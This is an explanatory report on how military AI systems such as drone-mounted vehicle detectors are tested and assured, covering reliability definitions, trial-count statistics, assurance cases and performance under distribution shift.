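# Reliability and assurance requirements for military AI, and the trustworthy-AI frameworks states have adopted

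## What does it mean to assure a military AI system?

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will do what its users require in its intended use. Armed forces want that confidence before they rely on artificial intelligence (AI), which they now use to recognise vehicles in drone footage, propose targets, draft plans and steer weapons. Engineers have tested aircraft, missiles and control software for decades, and much of their practice also applies to AI. Some of it does not, because developers train most of today's AI on examples instead of writing it line by line, and nobody can tell by inspecting the trained system what it will do in a situation the examples left out.

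### Three kinds of system

"Military AI" covers software with very different jobs. Recognition software sits inside a weapon or a sensor and labels whatever the sensor picks up. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) gives the example of a surveillance platform watching a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. The example is fair, though Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services for AI, so he has an interest in the remedy he recommends, which is more testing. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats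 autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of carrying out the task.

A decision support system informs or recommends a decision that a person makes. In targeting, it might recommend a strike on a command post near a school. The commander has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Testers cannot score such a recommendation as simply right or wrong, as they can when software labels an object as a truck. Callahan proposes that they also check whether the software offers alternatives, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack.

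Other systems include the language models that staff officers use, for instance to draft operational plans faster, and AI agents, which are built on a language model and use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent might search a store of intelligence reports, compile a table from them and file a request for supplies. Users apply these models to tasks that nobody trained them for, so testers have to find out, according to the Pentagon's guidebook, which tasks a model is reliable for as well as how well it does each one. A language model can also produce the targeting recommendation in the command post example, so a single product may raise both sets of problems.

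### The basic terms

The international systems and software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, in the wording reproduced by the security consultancy NCC Group (2026). Assurance therefore applies to a specific claim about a system, not to the system in general. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) at the Pentagon's AI office and two American research organisations, provides such a claim for defence. It is that the system will do what it is meant to do and bring no unacceptable risks, from its design to its disposal, for as long as it operates within its defined scope. The framework sets no level of performance or risk that a system must reach, so somebody has to choose one for each system.

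Assurance also has to give particular groups confidence in the system. The cover note to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Britain's directive on military AI, lists the ministry's leadership, its staff, Parliament and the public as those the ministry must assure. Confidence in a system is different from permission for it to act. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introduction from the British defence laboratory, reminds readers that even a trustworthy system should not do just anything without supervision.

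Test and evaluation supplies most of the evidence for assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a policy paper last updated in January 2026, describes it as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. Developmental testing is meant to find a system's faults and limits while engineers are still building it. In operational testing, military users operate the system under realistic conditions.

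Verification and validation are narrower terms than assurance. The University of York's glossary for autonomous systems defines verification as checking that a system complies with its specification, and validation as checking that the specification itself is correct. If a specification calls for a detector that finds tanks at two kilometres in daylight, verification would check whether the detector does so, while validation would check whether the unit needed one that works at night. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they tune a model during development, so a report that a model "passed validation" may mean only that it performed well on those examples.

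A system's operating envelope is the set of stated conditions (terrain, weather, sensors, targets, enemy action) in which it should work. For an aircraft, these might be a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and the permissible weather.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, the claim that a detector is fit to cue one brigade's gunners would rest on smaller claims: that the training images cover the brigade's terrain, that the detector reaches the required accuracy on images it has never seen, and that gunners notice when it goes wrong. Test reports, records of where the data came from, or trials with soldiers would support each of these. Assurance cases have a history in defence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021), written for Dstl, provides model arguments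 for systems with machine-learning components.

Kapusta and colleagues favour the assurance case because separate reviews can each pass a system that is unsafe as a whole. In their example, security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group examines whether a doctored sensor input could make the robot manoeuvre dangerously. A single argument covering the whole system would make that gap visible, provided that someone thought to include a claim about such inputs.

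### Four properties and one detector

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive of June 2026 that also orders changes to several American policies, requires that the AI which national security agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. Section 6 contains the definitions:

- Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
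- Robustness is the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a particular set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to watch how a system operates and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed".

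A system can have one of these properties without the other. In an invented example, an army requires a drone-mounted detector to find at least 95 of every 100 tanks in summer daylight over open country. The detector finds 97 there, so it is reliable. After snowfall it finds only 50, so it is not robust. The developer retrains it on images from all seasons, and the new version finds 80 in summer and 79 in snow. It now maintains its level of performance when conditions change, so it is robust by the White House's definition, but it is no longer reliable because it finds fewer than 95 in both conditions.

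Controllability is independent of both. Even the poor version of the detector is controllable if the drone sends its pictures and the detector's labels to an operator who can overrule them. Nobody can correct the good version after launch if it is in a missile with no data link.

Steerability applies less well to a detector, and the drafters seem to have had language models in mind. An officer can tell a language model in plain words to rank air-defence vehicles above trucks, but a detector with a fixed list of labels may need new training before it treats the two differently.

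American documents do not agree on what the terms mean. The Pentagon's guidebook defines robustness as avoiding unacceptably poor performance whatever the input or mission. This is a worst-case standard, and the all-season detector would fail it if the army considers detecting 80 tanks in 100 unacceptable. A contractor's promise of a "robust" system means little unless the contract defines the term and sets a numerical threshold.

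### Why learned software strains older methods

The Pentagon's guidebook recommends standard software testing for AI programs that follow rules written by people, and it identifies no special difficulty in testing them. Machine learning is harder to test. Developers don't write the model's procedure themselves but train the model on a large number of examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs.

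The first difficulty in assuring a learned model is specifying what it should do. Developers train it on examples because nobody can write down what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light and half under netting, the way an engineer can specify a braking distance. The examples then serve as the specification, so if they omit a case, nobody has specified what the system should do in it. *Verification of the learned model*, the University of York's guidance for developers, requires evidence that covers every defined operating scenario and tests that use data the model did not learn from. Both requirements are sensible, but meeting them does not show that anyone defined the right scenarios.

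Training data determine how an AI system behaves, so they need testing too. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, requires planners to document each dataset's source, coverage and limits. Testers must also account for randomness in training, because training twice on the same data can produce different models.

When a learned model fails, there is usually no faulty part to find. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of internal numbers, called parameters, and most have no individual meaning that an engineer could inspect. Some methods of explaining a model's outputs give partial insight into why an error occurred, but they do not identify a faulty part. Software also does not wear out, so the average time between failures, a common measure of reliability, describes it badly.

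The errors are also hard to locate in advance. An aircraft behaves smoothly across most of its operating envelope, and testers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, no theory makes such predictions possible for most machine learning. Very small changes in the input can produce sharply different outputs, and regions of bad performance can be scattered through the middle of the envelope. A test plan that samples a few conditions and assumes smooth behaviour between them will make the system look more predictable than it is.

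The last difficulty is that updates can make earlier test results unreliable. Engineers who change one module of conventional software can often argue that the rest is untouched, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, including on cases it used to get right. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers should also consider the effects of changes as minor as compressing the model to fit a smaller computer. The standard remedy is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change. This takes time, and the UK Ministry of Defence expects some systems to need updates within minutes or hours.

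All this applies to models trained on labelled examples, the best understood case. The Pentagon's December 2024 manual expressly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

### What war adds

Developers of driverless cars face most of these problems too, but they can film as many roads as they like. An army rarely has thousands of pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle, and is even less likely to have the vehicle itself. The UK Ministry of Defence believes that neither live trials nor isolated simulations can usefully represent an advanced adversary's systems. British ranges also cannot easily reproduce the jammed and crowded radio spectrum of a modern battlefield. Developers can fill gaps in the data with synthetic images, but the quality of these images depends on how accurately someone has guessed what the real thing looks like.

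Unlike pedestrians in front of a car's camera, enemy soldiers also try to defeat the system's sensors. They paint, cover and disguise vehicles, and change their tactics once they learn what the sensors look for. Test results therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the software, which is why Callahan calls a single check before deployment dangerously insufficient. Opponents may also attack the data or the model directly.

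The need for secrecy makes realistic testing difficult. The UK Ministry of Defence says satellites now watch outdoor trials persistently enough to undermine their security. A realistic trial may therefore show an adversary exactly what a system can do. Moving the trial indoors or into simulation protects the secret but makes the trial somewhat less realistic.

Misidentifying a target can kill civilians or friendly troops, and missing a threat can leave a unit exposed to an attacker it could have stopped. Systematic error is a particular worry with learned software because, unlike individual sentries, a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

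The case for assurance has to be weighed against the harm of fielding systems late. Kapusta and colleagues argue that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it has fielded equipment in the past, and they blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about what testing and assurance require. The White House accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy". The argument for speed has merit, since soldiers can die because they lack a system that was good enough a year earlier. But neither document estimates how much harm delay has caused, and without an estimate nobody can say how much testing is worth giving up to field a system a month sooner.

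### Who does what

Several people share the work of assuring a system. The developer builds and trains it and knows most about the data. Good practice is for the developer to hand over a model card and a data card, short documents that record the model's intended uses, its known weaknesses and the origin of its training examples. The buyer's programme manager has to get testers access to the training data and the model's technical details. Under the Pentagon's manual, the programme manager also decides in advance which events after fielding will trigger new tests.

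The test authority judges performance independently of the developer. In the United States, an operational test agency keeps a set of test examples that the developer never sees, so that the developer cannot tune the system to them. None of these examples appear in the training data. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it should grow over time.

In a legal weapons review, a lawyer examines whether forces can use a new weapon lawfully. For an AI system, the lawyer depends heavily on the testers. To judge whether a detector can distinguish fighters' pickup trucks from farmers', for example, the lawyer needs its error rates for such trucks in conditions like those of the planned operation. If the developer later retrains the model, the review rests on error rates for a version no longer in use.

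The approving official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using information from testers. The Pentagon's guidebook states that accountability for using a system lies outside the testers' function. For autonomous weapons, it describes two reviews by a senior panel, one before formal development begins and one before fielding.

The commander chooses where and against whom to use the system. For Kapusta and colleagues, a fielded system's assurance depends on it continuing to operate within scope. If a commander takes the summer-trained detector to a winter front, it is outside that scope, and the evidence behind its approval no longer applies, even though the software is unchanged.

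## How much testing shows that a system is reliable?

Testers can show, at a stated level of confidence, that a system fails in less than a given share of uses, but no amount of testing can show that it will never fail. To be 95% confident that failures occur in under 1% of uses, they need 299 trials without a failure, and for 0.1% they need 2,995. Both numbers hold only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Military trials often meet neither condition, so armies also rely on simulation and on structured arguments that combine several kinds of evidence.

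### From the task to the field

Testers begin by stating the task and the operating envelope, because a failure rate means little until they have defined a failure and a use. If a detector that finds vehicles in drone video misses a tank in one frame and finds it in the next, the testers have to decide whether that is a failure. They also have to decide whether a "use" is one vehicle or one flight. A detector that misses 1% of vehicles, independently of each other, will miss at least one on 63% of flights that pass over a hundred of them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's core rules for buying software are less specific than separate guidance from its AI office about operating envelopes and about pass marks for systems whose results vary by chance.

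*Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The first is to draw test data from conditions as close as possible to those of operational use. A longer version, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), accepts that armies may have to add synthetic data, but calls for assurance about where all the data came from and who has had custody of them. Testers should also look for near-copies, because if neighbouring frames from one flight end up in both the training data and the test data, the model can score well on pictures nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

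Testing the model alone is the cheapest stage. A computer can run a detector through thousands of stored images overnight, and testers can count misses and false alarms separately for each vehicle type, season and distance. But these tests don't show how well the detector will work on the drone, where the camera shakes, the radio link degrades the picture and the computer may drop frames. The experts therefore want tests of the whole system, including its connections to older equipment, as well as tests of each component.

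Trials with operators come next. In the longer version, testers use these trials to find out how far people can supervise the system under operational conditions. An analyst who checks ten detections an hour at a desk may not manage two hundred an hour in a command vehicle at night. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals separately with systems that greatly reduce or remove the operator's role.

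Operational trials come next, ideally against people who play a competent enemy. Each trial requires aircraft, a range, soldiers, and vehicles for the system to find, so there may be only a few dozen trials. After fielding, the unit monitors the system, and testers repeat their tests after every update. The experts also want new tests before each redeployment to a different environment, though these can be narrower than the originals.

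Trials become more realistic but fewer along this sequence. A developer can test a model on 100,000 stored images, but no brigade will fly that many sorties to test it.

### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Salako and Zhao (2022) start from the same expression in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, which concerns software for nuclear plants and driverless cars.

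Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more choose n so that a system with a rate of exactly 1% would get through all n trials only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the number of trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. With p = 0.001, it is 2,994.2, so they need 2,995. Three divided by p is close enough for mental arithmetic.

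The 95% confidence level means that a system that fails in 1% or more of uses would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of failing less often than that, because that chance also depends on how many of the systems developers submit are unreliable.

Systems that meet the requirement can also fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a system with a rate of 0.1% will fail at least once about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants to pass therefore needs either a system much better than the requirement or a longer test that allows some failures.

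The probability of at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For p = 0.01 it falls to 5% at 473 trials, so allowing one failure raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473. Testers have to decide beforehand which test they are running. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 whenever they see one failure, they will pass a system with a 1% failure rate about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Also, 473 trials are enough only if nobody changes the system after the failure. A model retrained to fix the fault is a different model, and strictly its count starts again at zero.

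It is unclear whether learned models can meet strict limits at all. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the error rate of common classification models at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The strictest safety level for civilian machinery allows a safety function to fail between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times. Models have improved since 2022, but showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 still takes nearly 300,000 trials without a failure.

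### Trials that are not independent

Photographing one tank 299 times does not provide 299 independent trials. If the detector misses the tank in one picture, it will probably miss it in the next, because the angle, light and paint are nearly the same.

Salako and Zhao list reasons why software failures cluster. A run of similar inputs can all fall in the range where the software fails. One failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely. Conditions can also get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. A battle could produce all of these, for example when smoke drifts across a drone's view for ten minutes.

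Survey statisticians correct for clustered observations by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number in each group and r is the correlation within a group. If a trial had ten flights with 30 sightings each, and the correlation within a flight were 0.5, the 300 sightings would be worth about 19 independent ones. If all 300 were successes, the trial would seem to satisfy the 1% rule, but 19 independent successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 15%.

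Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can, but does not always, make a system look more reliable than it is. They also find that, in some scenarios, a system that has run without failure deserves less confidence than one that has failed a few times. If failures come in long runs, so do successes, and a clean record may only mean that the system has not yet reached a run of failures. A failure with successes before and after it is evidence that failures do not cluster.

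### Trials that do not resemble the war

Even independent trials can mislead if their mix of conditions differs from the mix the system will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has roughly four cats for every three dogs, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time. Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting the results to match Germany's ratio of cats to dogs.

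His remedy, worked out for driverless trains, is to model the operating envelope with probabilities. Engineers specify the conditions a train can meet, how common each one is and how they depend on each other (it is usually warmer in summer, for example). Software combines this information into a full probability distribution, and testers draw cases in proportion to their probability.

Railway engineers can measure how often trains meet level crossings and fog, but nobody can measure how often a military system will meet each condition in a war that has not started. The enemy will also change those frequencies. If a detector does badly on vehicles under netting, the enemy will soon use more netting. Reweighting the test results to match the new frequencies can correct for that only if the tests included some netted vehicles. Conditions that the tests left out need tests of their own.

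Proportional sampling also produces few trials of rare cases. A condition that makes up 0.5% of uses has a 22% chance of being absent from 299 randomly drawn trials. A system could fail every time in that condition and still meet an overall failure limit of 1%. If the condition is an ambulance parked beside a military truck, the average failure rate is the wrong measure. Testers can include many more such cases than random sampling would, report their results separately, and reweight the overall failure rate to match how often each condition occurs in use.

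### Rare targets and false alarms

When targets are rare, a detector with a low error rate can still be wrong in most of its alerts. For example, a drone might pass over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military and the rest civilian. If its detector flags 95% of the military objects (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the civilian objects unflagged (its specificity), it will flag 95 military objects and 495 civilian ones, so about 84% of its alerts will be wrong.

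- Of the 100 military objects, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 civilian objects, it wrongly flags 5%, which is 495.
- It therefore flags 590 objects in all, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are military.

This detector is 95% accurate, since it labels 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

On a test range where half the objects are military, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts on a range is so dependent on that mix that it is a poor guide to the share over a town. To predict that share, a commander needs the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and an estimate of how common military objects are in the area, which may be little better than a guess.

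In this example, the developer would have to raise the specificity to 99.9%, or one false alarm per 1,000 civilian objects, for about 90% of alerts to be correct. Under the zero-failure rule, the developer would have to test the system on 2,995 civilian objects without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below that level. Footage of civilian vehicles for such a test is easy to collect. A human reviewer may also remove some false alerts, but only those they recognise as false.

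### Simulation and earlier evidence

Simulation can provide the large number of test runs that live trials cannot. A developer can fly a virtual drone a hundred thousand times, in every season and at a wide range of altitudes. Bloomfield and colleagues think it may be feasible to test a complete autonomous system sufficiently if engineers can automate the tests, or if they are highly confident that the simulation is realistic.

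It is hard to become confident that a system is reliable through simulation alone. A hundred thousand simulated flights without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator models a tank's heat signature incorrectly, running more flights does not help, because every flight repeats the error.

Testers should therefore use some of their scarce live trials to check the simulator. They can run the same missions live and in simulation, compare the results, and trust the simulation only for conditions close to those where the two agreed. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, likewise wants testers to combine digital models with live data, both to validate and to update the models. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* says test plans should state in advance how much simulation testers will use, how faithful it has to be and how they will validate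 it. It singles out systems that an enemy is likely to deceive. For these, the simulation must also include a realistic enemy, which is probably the hardest part to check.

Armies can also use what they knew before the trials began, through Bayesian methods that combine an assessor's earlier confidence in a system with the test results. Bloomfield and colleagues apply a cautious version to driverless cars. An assessor who cannot justify a complete set of prior beliefs states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that. If assessors already have fairly high confidence in the car, the failure-free distance it must drive can fall to a feasible level. For a military detector, the prior evidence might be the record of an earlier version in similar terrain.

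Relying on earlier confidence in a system saves trials only if that confidence was justified, and retraining a model makes the previous version's record less relevant. Salako and Zhao add that assessors with too little initial confidence in a system should not start testing, because even favourable results will eventually lower their confidence and the testing will be futile.

The US Department of Defense also recommends formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, to complement physical tests. A proof can cover every input within stated bounds, while physical tests cover only a sample. Proofs work only for properties that can be defined exactly, such as a drone never descending below a certain height. They can't show that a system recognises tanks correctly, because no one can define exactly what a tank looks like in an image.

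### An assurance case for the detector

Simulations, live trials, proofs and past service records are different kinds of evidence, and no formula combines them into one failure rate. An assurance case brings them together in one argument. As Adler and Klaes describe it, each step from smaller claims to a larger one also depends on stated assumptions.

The framework that Kapusta and colleagues published in April 2025 spreads this work over three phases:

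1. **Prepare for assurance.** The developer documents the mission, the system and its scope, including foreseeable misuse, and writes down the claims. The developer also settles in advance what evidence each claim needs and how people will review and accept the argument. All this goes into an assurance plan.
2. **Establish assurance.** The developer plans an assessment, carries it out, fixes the problems it turns up and checks that the fixes work. This repeats until the relevant stakeholders accept the top-level claim.
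3. **Maintain assurance.** After fielding, the system's operators and managers watch its performance, the conditions it meets and any drift in the data. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a risk that nobody anticipated. What they find can send the system back to an earlier phase.

Programmes can reuse documents they already produce for safety or cybersecurity, which should spare them some duplicate testing. The framework does not specify who does what, and developers set the procedures and criteria that others will use to judge their systems. This is convenient because developers know the system best, but a buyer should want a say in the criteria before testing produces any results.

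In an invented case for the drone-mounted detector, the top-level claim is that, in daylight from April to October and over open country, the detector helps a brigade's analysts find armoured vehicles without unacceptable risk to civilians.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The test images represent the brigade's area | A record of the place, date and source of each image | The enemy has no vehicle types that the images lack |
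| The detector misses fewer than 5% of armoured vehicles | Eight misses in 300 independent passes | Crews on the range hid their vehicles as well as the enemy will |
| It flags fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles | No false alarms on 2,995 civilian vehicles | Local people drive similar vehicles |
| Analysts reject most of the remaining false alarms | A trial with the brigade's analysts at a wartime workload | Analysts in service have the same training and time |
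| The brigade will notice if performance drops | Weekly checks of detections against confirmed vehicles | The brigade can confirm enough vehicles to see a trend |

Eight misses are few enough because a detector that missed 5% of vehicles would miss eight or fewer only about 3% of the time. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the numbers. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that can detect factory workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what the workers wear. An army cannot restrict what the enemy wears, so it can only watch for signs that an assumption no longer holds.

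The paper also suggests building large cases from smaller ones. The detector's supplier might guarantee a miss rate for sufficiently sharp pictures, and the drone's manufacturer would then have to show that its camera takes such pictures in flight.

Doubts about individual claims add up. If each of the five supporting claims had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was false. A reader who saw "95%" beside every claim could easily be too confident in the conclusion.

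### An argument can be tidy and wrong

Someone who wants a system approved can choose the evidence that fits and word the claims to suit it. The detector's case would look just as neat if an armed group had begun to weld steel plates onto pickup trucks, or if the range crews had parked their vehicles in the open to finish early. A structured document may even make the problem worse, because busy officials tend to trust a table that looks complete.

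Adler and Klaes reply, in effect, that a safety case without a written argument still depends on an unwritten one. When a safety standard prescribes a list of measures, an auditor can check every required document without seeing why the measures together make the system safe. The people who drafted the standard had reasons for choosing those measures but left them unwritten, and they may have assumed that safety functions were simple and did not have to interpret a complicated scene. That assumption is false for a learned detector, but the auditor cannot tell this from the checklist. A written argument may also be wrong, but a critic can point to the faulty step.

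That helps only if someone challenges the case. Kapusta and colleagues separate reviewing the case from accepting it. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* goes further and calls for red teams, groups that challenge the assumptions and logic of a system's design and deployment before anyone fields it. A red team for the detector would ask how the crews on the range had hidden their vehicles. The team needs access to the raw results and enough independence to report bad news, and a developer in a hurry may be reluctant to grant either.

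These replies seem right, but they rest on reasoning rather than evidence from practice. Kapusta and colleagues describe a process but report no trial of it, and Adler and Klaes drew their conclusions from a workshop with specialists in civilian machinery. An assurance case can show which trials are missing, but it is a weak substitute for running them.

The experts behind the 22 practices advise states to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with these systems. CNAS uses the term to mean meeting a new product of unknown effect with "caution, pause, and review", which is hard to reconcile with the American wish to field AI faster. The experts spoke for themselves, not for their governments. None of the practices specifies a number of trials, a failure rate or a confidence level, but the experts do ask states to consider publishing their criteria for deciding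 how rigorously to test safety-critical components.

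## How are systems tested for conditions they were not trained on?

Testers keep whole conditions, such as one region, one season or one camera, out of a system's training data and measure how far its performance falls under those conditions. In one Dutch experiment, a model for finding vehicles in infrared drone footage scored less than half as well on footage from low-flying drones as on footage like its training data. No test programme covers every condition that may arise in a war, so armies also want software that warns them when conditions have changed. So far, such software works poorly on single images.

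### Sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. New terrain or a new season changes the background and light, and public image collections often don't include this variation. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on detecting drones with cameras, compares existing collections, one of which has 85,904 images but none with fog or falling rain or snow.

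A new sensor can make the same object look different, especially with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes. A vehicle's echo depends on its material, the angle from which the radar looks down, and where the turret points. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the angle or the sensor setting changes, partly because they rely on correlations that hold only within one dataset.

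The enemy can also change the conditions a system faces. It may bring in a new vehicle, cover an old one with netting, or change only its behaviour, for example by moving ammunition in civilian vans.

Snow on a tank changes the image but not the correct label, which is still "tank". Researchers call this covariate shift, and more varied training images can help with it. A harder case is what researchers usually call concept shift, where the correct label changes even though the image doesn't. For example, a white van that delivered bread last month may look exactly the same now that it carries mortar shells. The army needs fresh intelligence about who is driving such vans, because more photographs of them won't fix the problem and software that flags unusual images won't detect it.

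An object may also belong to a class that was absent from the model's training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic shift. A classifier with ten labels will assign one of them to a new kind of missile launcher, unless its developers have added a "none of these" option.

### One score can hide a weak condition

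Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of desert images and 60% of snow images. On a test set that is 90% desert and 10% snow, its overall accuracy is:

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 60% = 90.6%

On a set where 80% of the images show snow, it is:

0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 60% = 66.8%

The software is identical in both tests. A hypothetical rival classifier is right on 91% of desert images and 87% of snow images. It also scores 90.6% on the mostly desert set, so a buyer who sees only that score cannot tell the two classifiers apart. On the snowy set, the rival scores 87.8%, which is 21 points higher than the first classifier.

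Testers should report results for desert and snow separately and state how many images each figure is based on, because 60% means little if it comes from ten images of snow.

### Keeping a condition out of training

Testers divide the operating envelope into strata, for example by terrain, season, sensor and distance, then collect test data for each stratum and score the system on each one separately. If they change only one condition at a time, they can also tell what caused a drop in performance. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images for this purpose in six kinds of weather, with a baseline model for each.

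These tests show how the system performs in conditions its developers planned for. To estimate its performance in other conditions, testers hold back every image from one region or sensor until training and tuning are over. A random split of the images doesn't test this, because both sets come from the same places and cameras.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, ran such a test at TNO, a Dutch research institute. They trained a vehicle detector on three collections of infrared drone footage, filmed from roughly 40 to 120 metres. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector finds vehicles and outlines them accurately while raising few false alarms. The detector scored 63.3 on images held back from the three training collections, 50.8 on an unseen collection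 with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on another unseen collection filmed from 5 to 20 metres.

The team then added real infrared images from each new setting to the training data, and the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. The detector could evidently learn the new conditions when trained on them, but it could not generalize to them from the old ones.

Rainey and colleagues, at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, found that how much a model's accuracy drops in unfamiliar conditions can depend on the random numbers from which training starts. They trained 50 copies of one model on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, changing only those numbers. On real images from about the same downward angle as in training, the copies' accuracy ranged from about 70% to 87%. At about 30 degrees, roughly twice the training angle, it ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, with a mean of 53.9%.

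The steep-angle set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so each figure is rough, but sampling error alone would not produce so wide a range. Scores on familiar angles partly predicted scores at the steep angle. Of four copies the team examined closely, the best and the worst remained so at the steep angle. The middle two had scored 81% and 82% in an earlier test but scored 67.5% and 44.7% at the steep angle. Testers therefore need to test the exact copy the army will field, since another copy trained the same way may behave quite differently.

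### Synthetic images

When real images of a condition are scarce, developers can make synthetic ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, explains that developers can add these images to the training data and testers can use them to probe a finished model. It also warns that synthetic images differ from real ones, which creates a distribution shift of its own. The effect was severe in the radar experiment, where models trained on plain simulated images were right on only 11% to 26% of real ones. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 92% after the team added heavy random noise to the training images. However, the team used real images to choose the amount of noise, so an army with no real images could not simply copy the method.

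Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested synthetic camouflage. They trained a detector on 360 ground-level photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. It scored 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The photographs were close-ups in which the vehicles were usually easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another.

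The team then used an image-editing model to add branches, nets and other coverings to the training photographs. With these images included, the detector scored 69.9, although it had never trained on a real camouflaged vehicle. Plain black bars across the photographs raised the score to 62.6, so some of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The editing model did badly with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering that was probably rare in its own training data, and the detector's score on that type fell from 75.4 to 70.9.

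Eker and colleagues turned colour photographs of the new settings into artificial infrared images. These also improved the detector, but real infrared images improved it more. One of their image generators made the detector worse because it moved vehicles within the picture, so the labels no longer matched the vehicles' positions.

| Experiment | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Best score with synthetic images | Score with real images of the new conditions |
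|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eker and colleagues, similar viewpoint | 63.3 | 50.8 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| Eker and colleagues, low-flying drones | 63.3 | 25.6 | 41.6 | 52.3 |
| Stein and colleagues, camouflage | 86.6 | 56.8 | 69.9 | Not tested |

The best scores in the first two rows come from a mix of artificial infrared images and greyscale copies of the colour photographs. Greyscale copies alone, which do not imitate heat, reached 59.3 and 33.7, so much of the gain came from showing the detector the new places and viewpoints.

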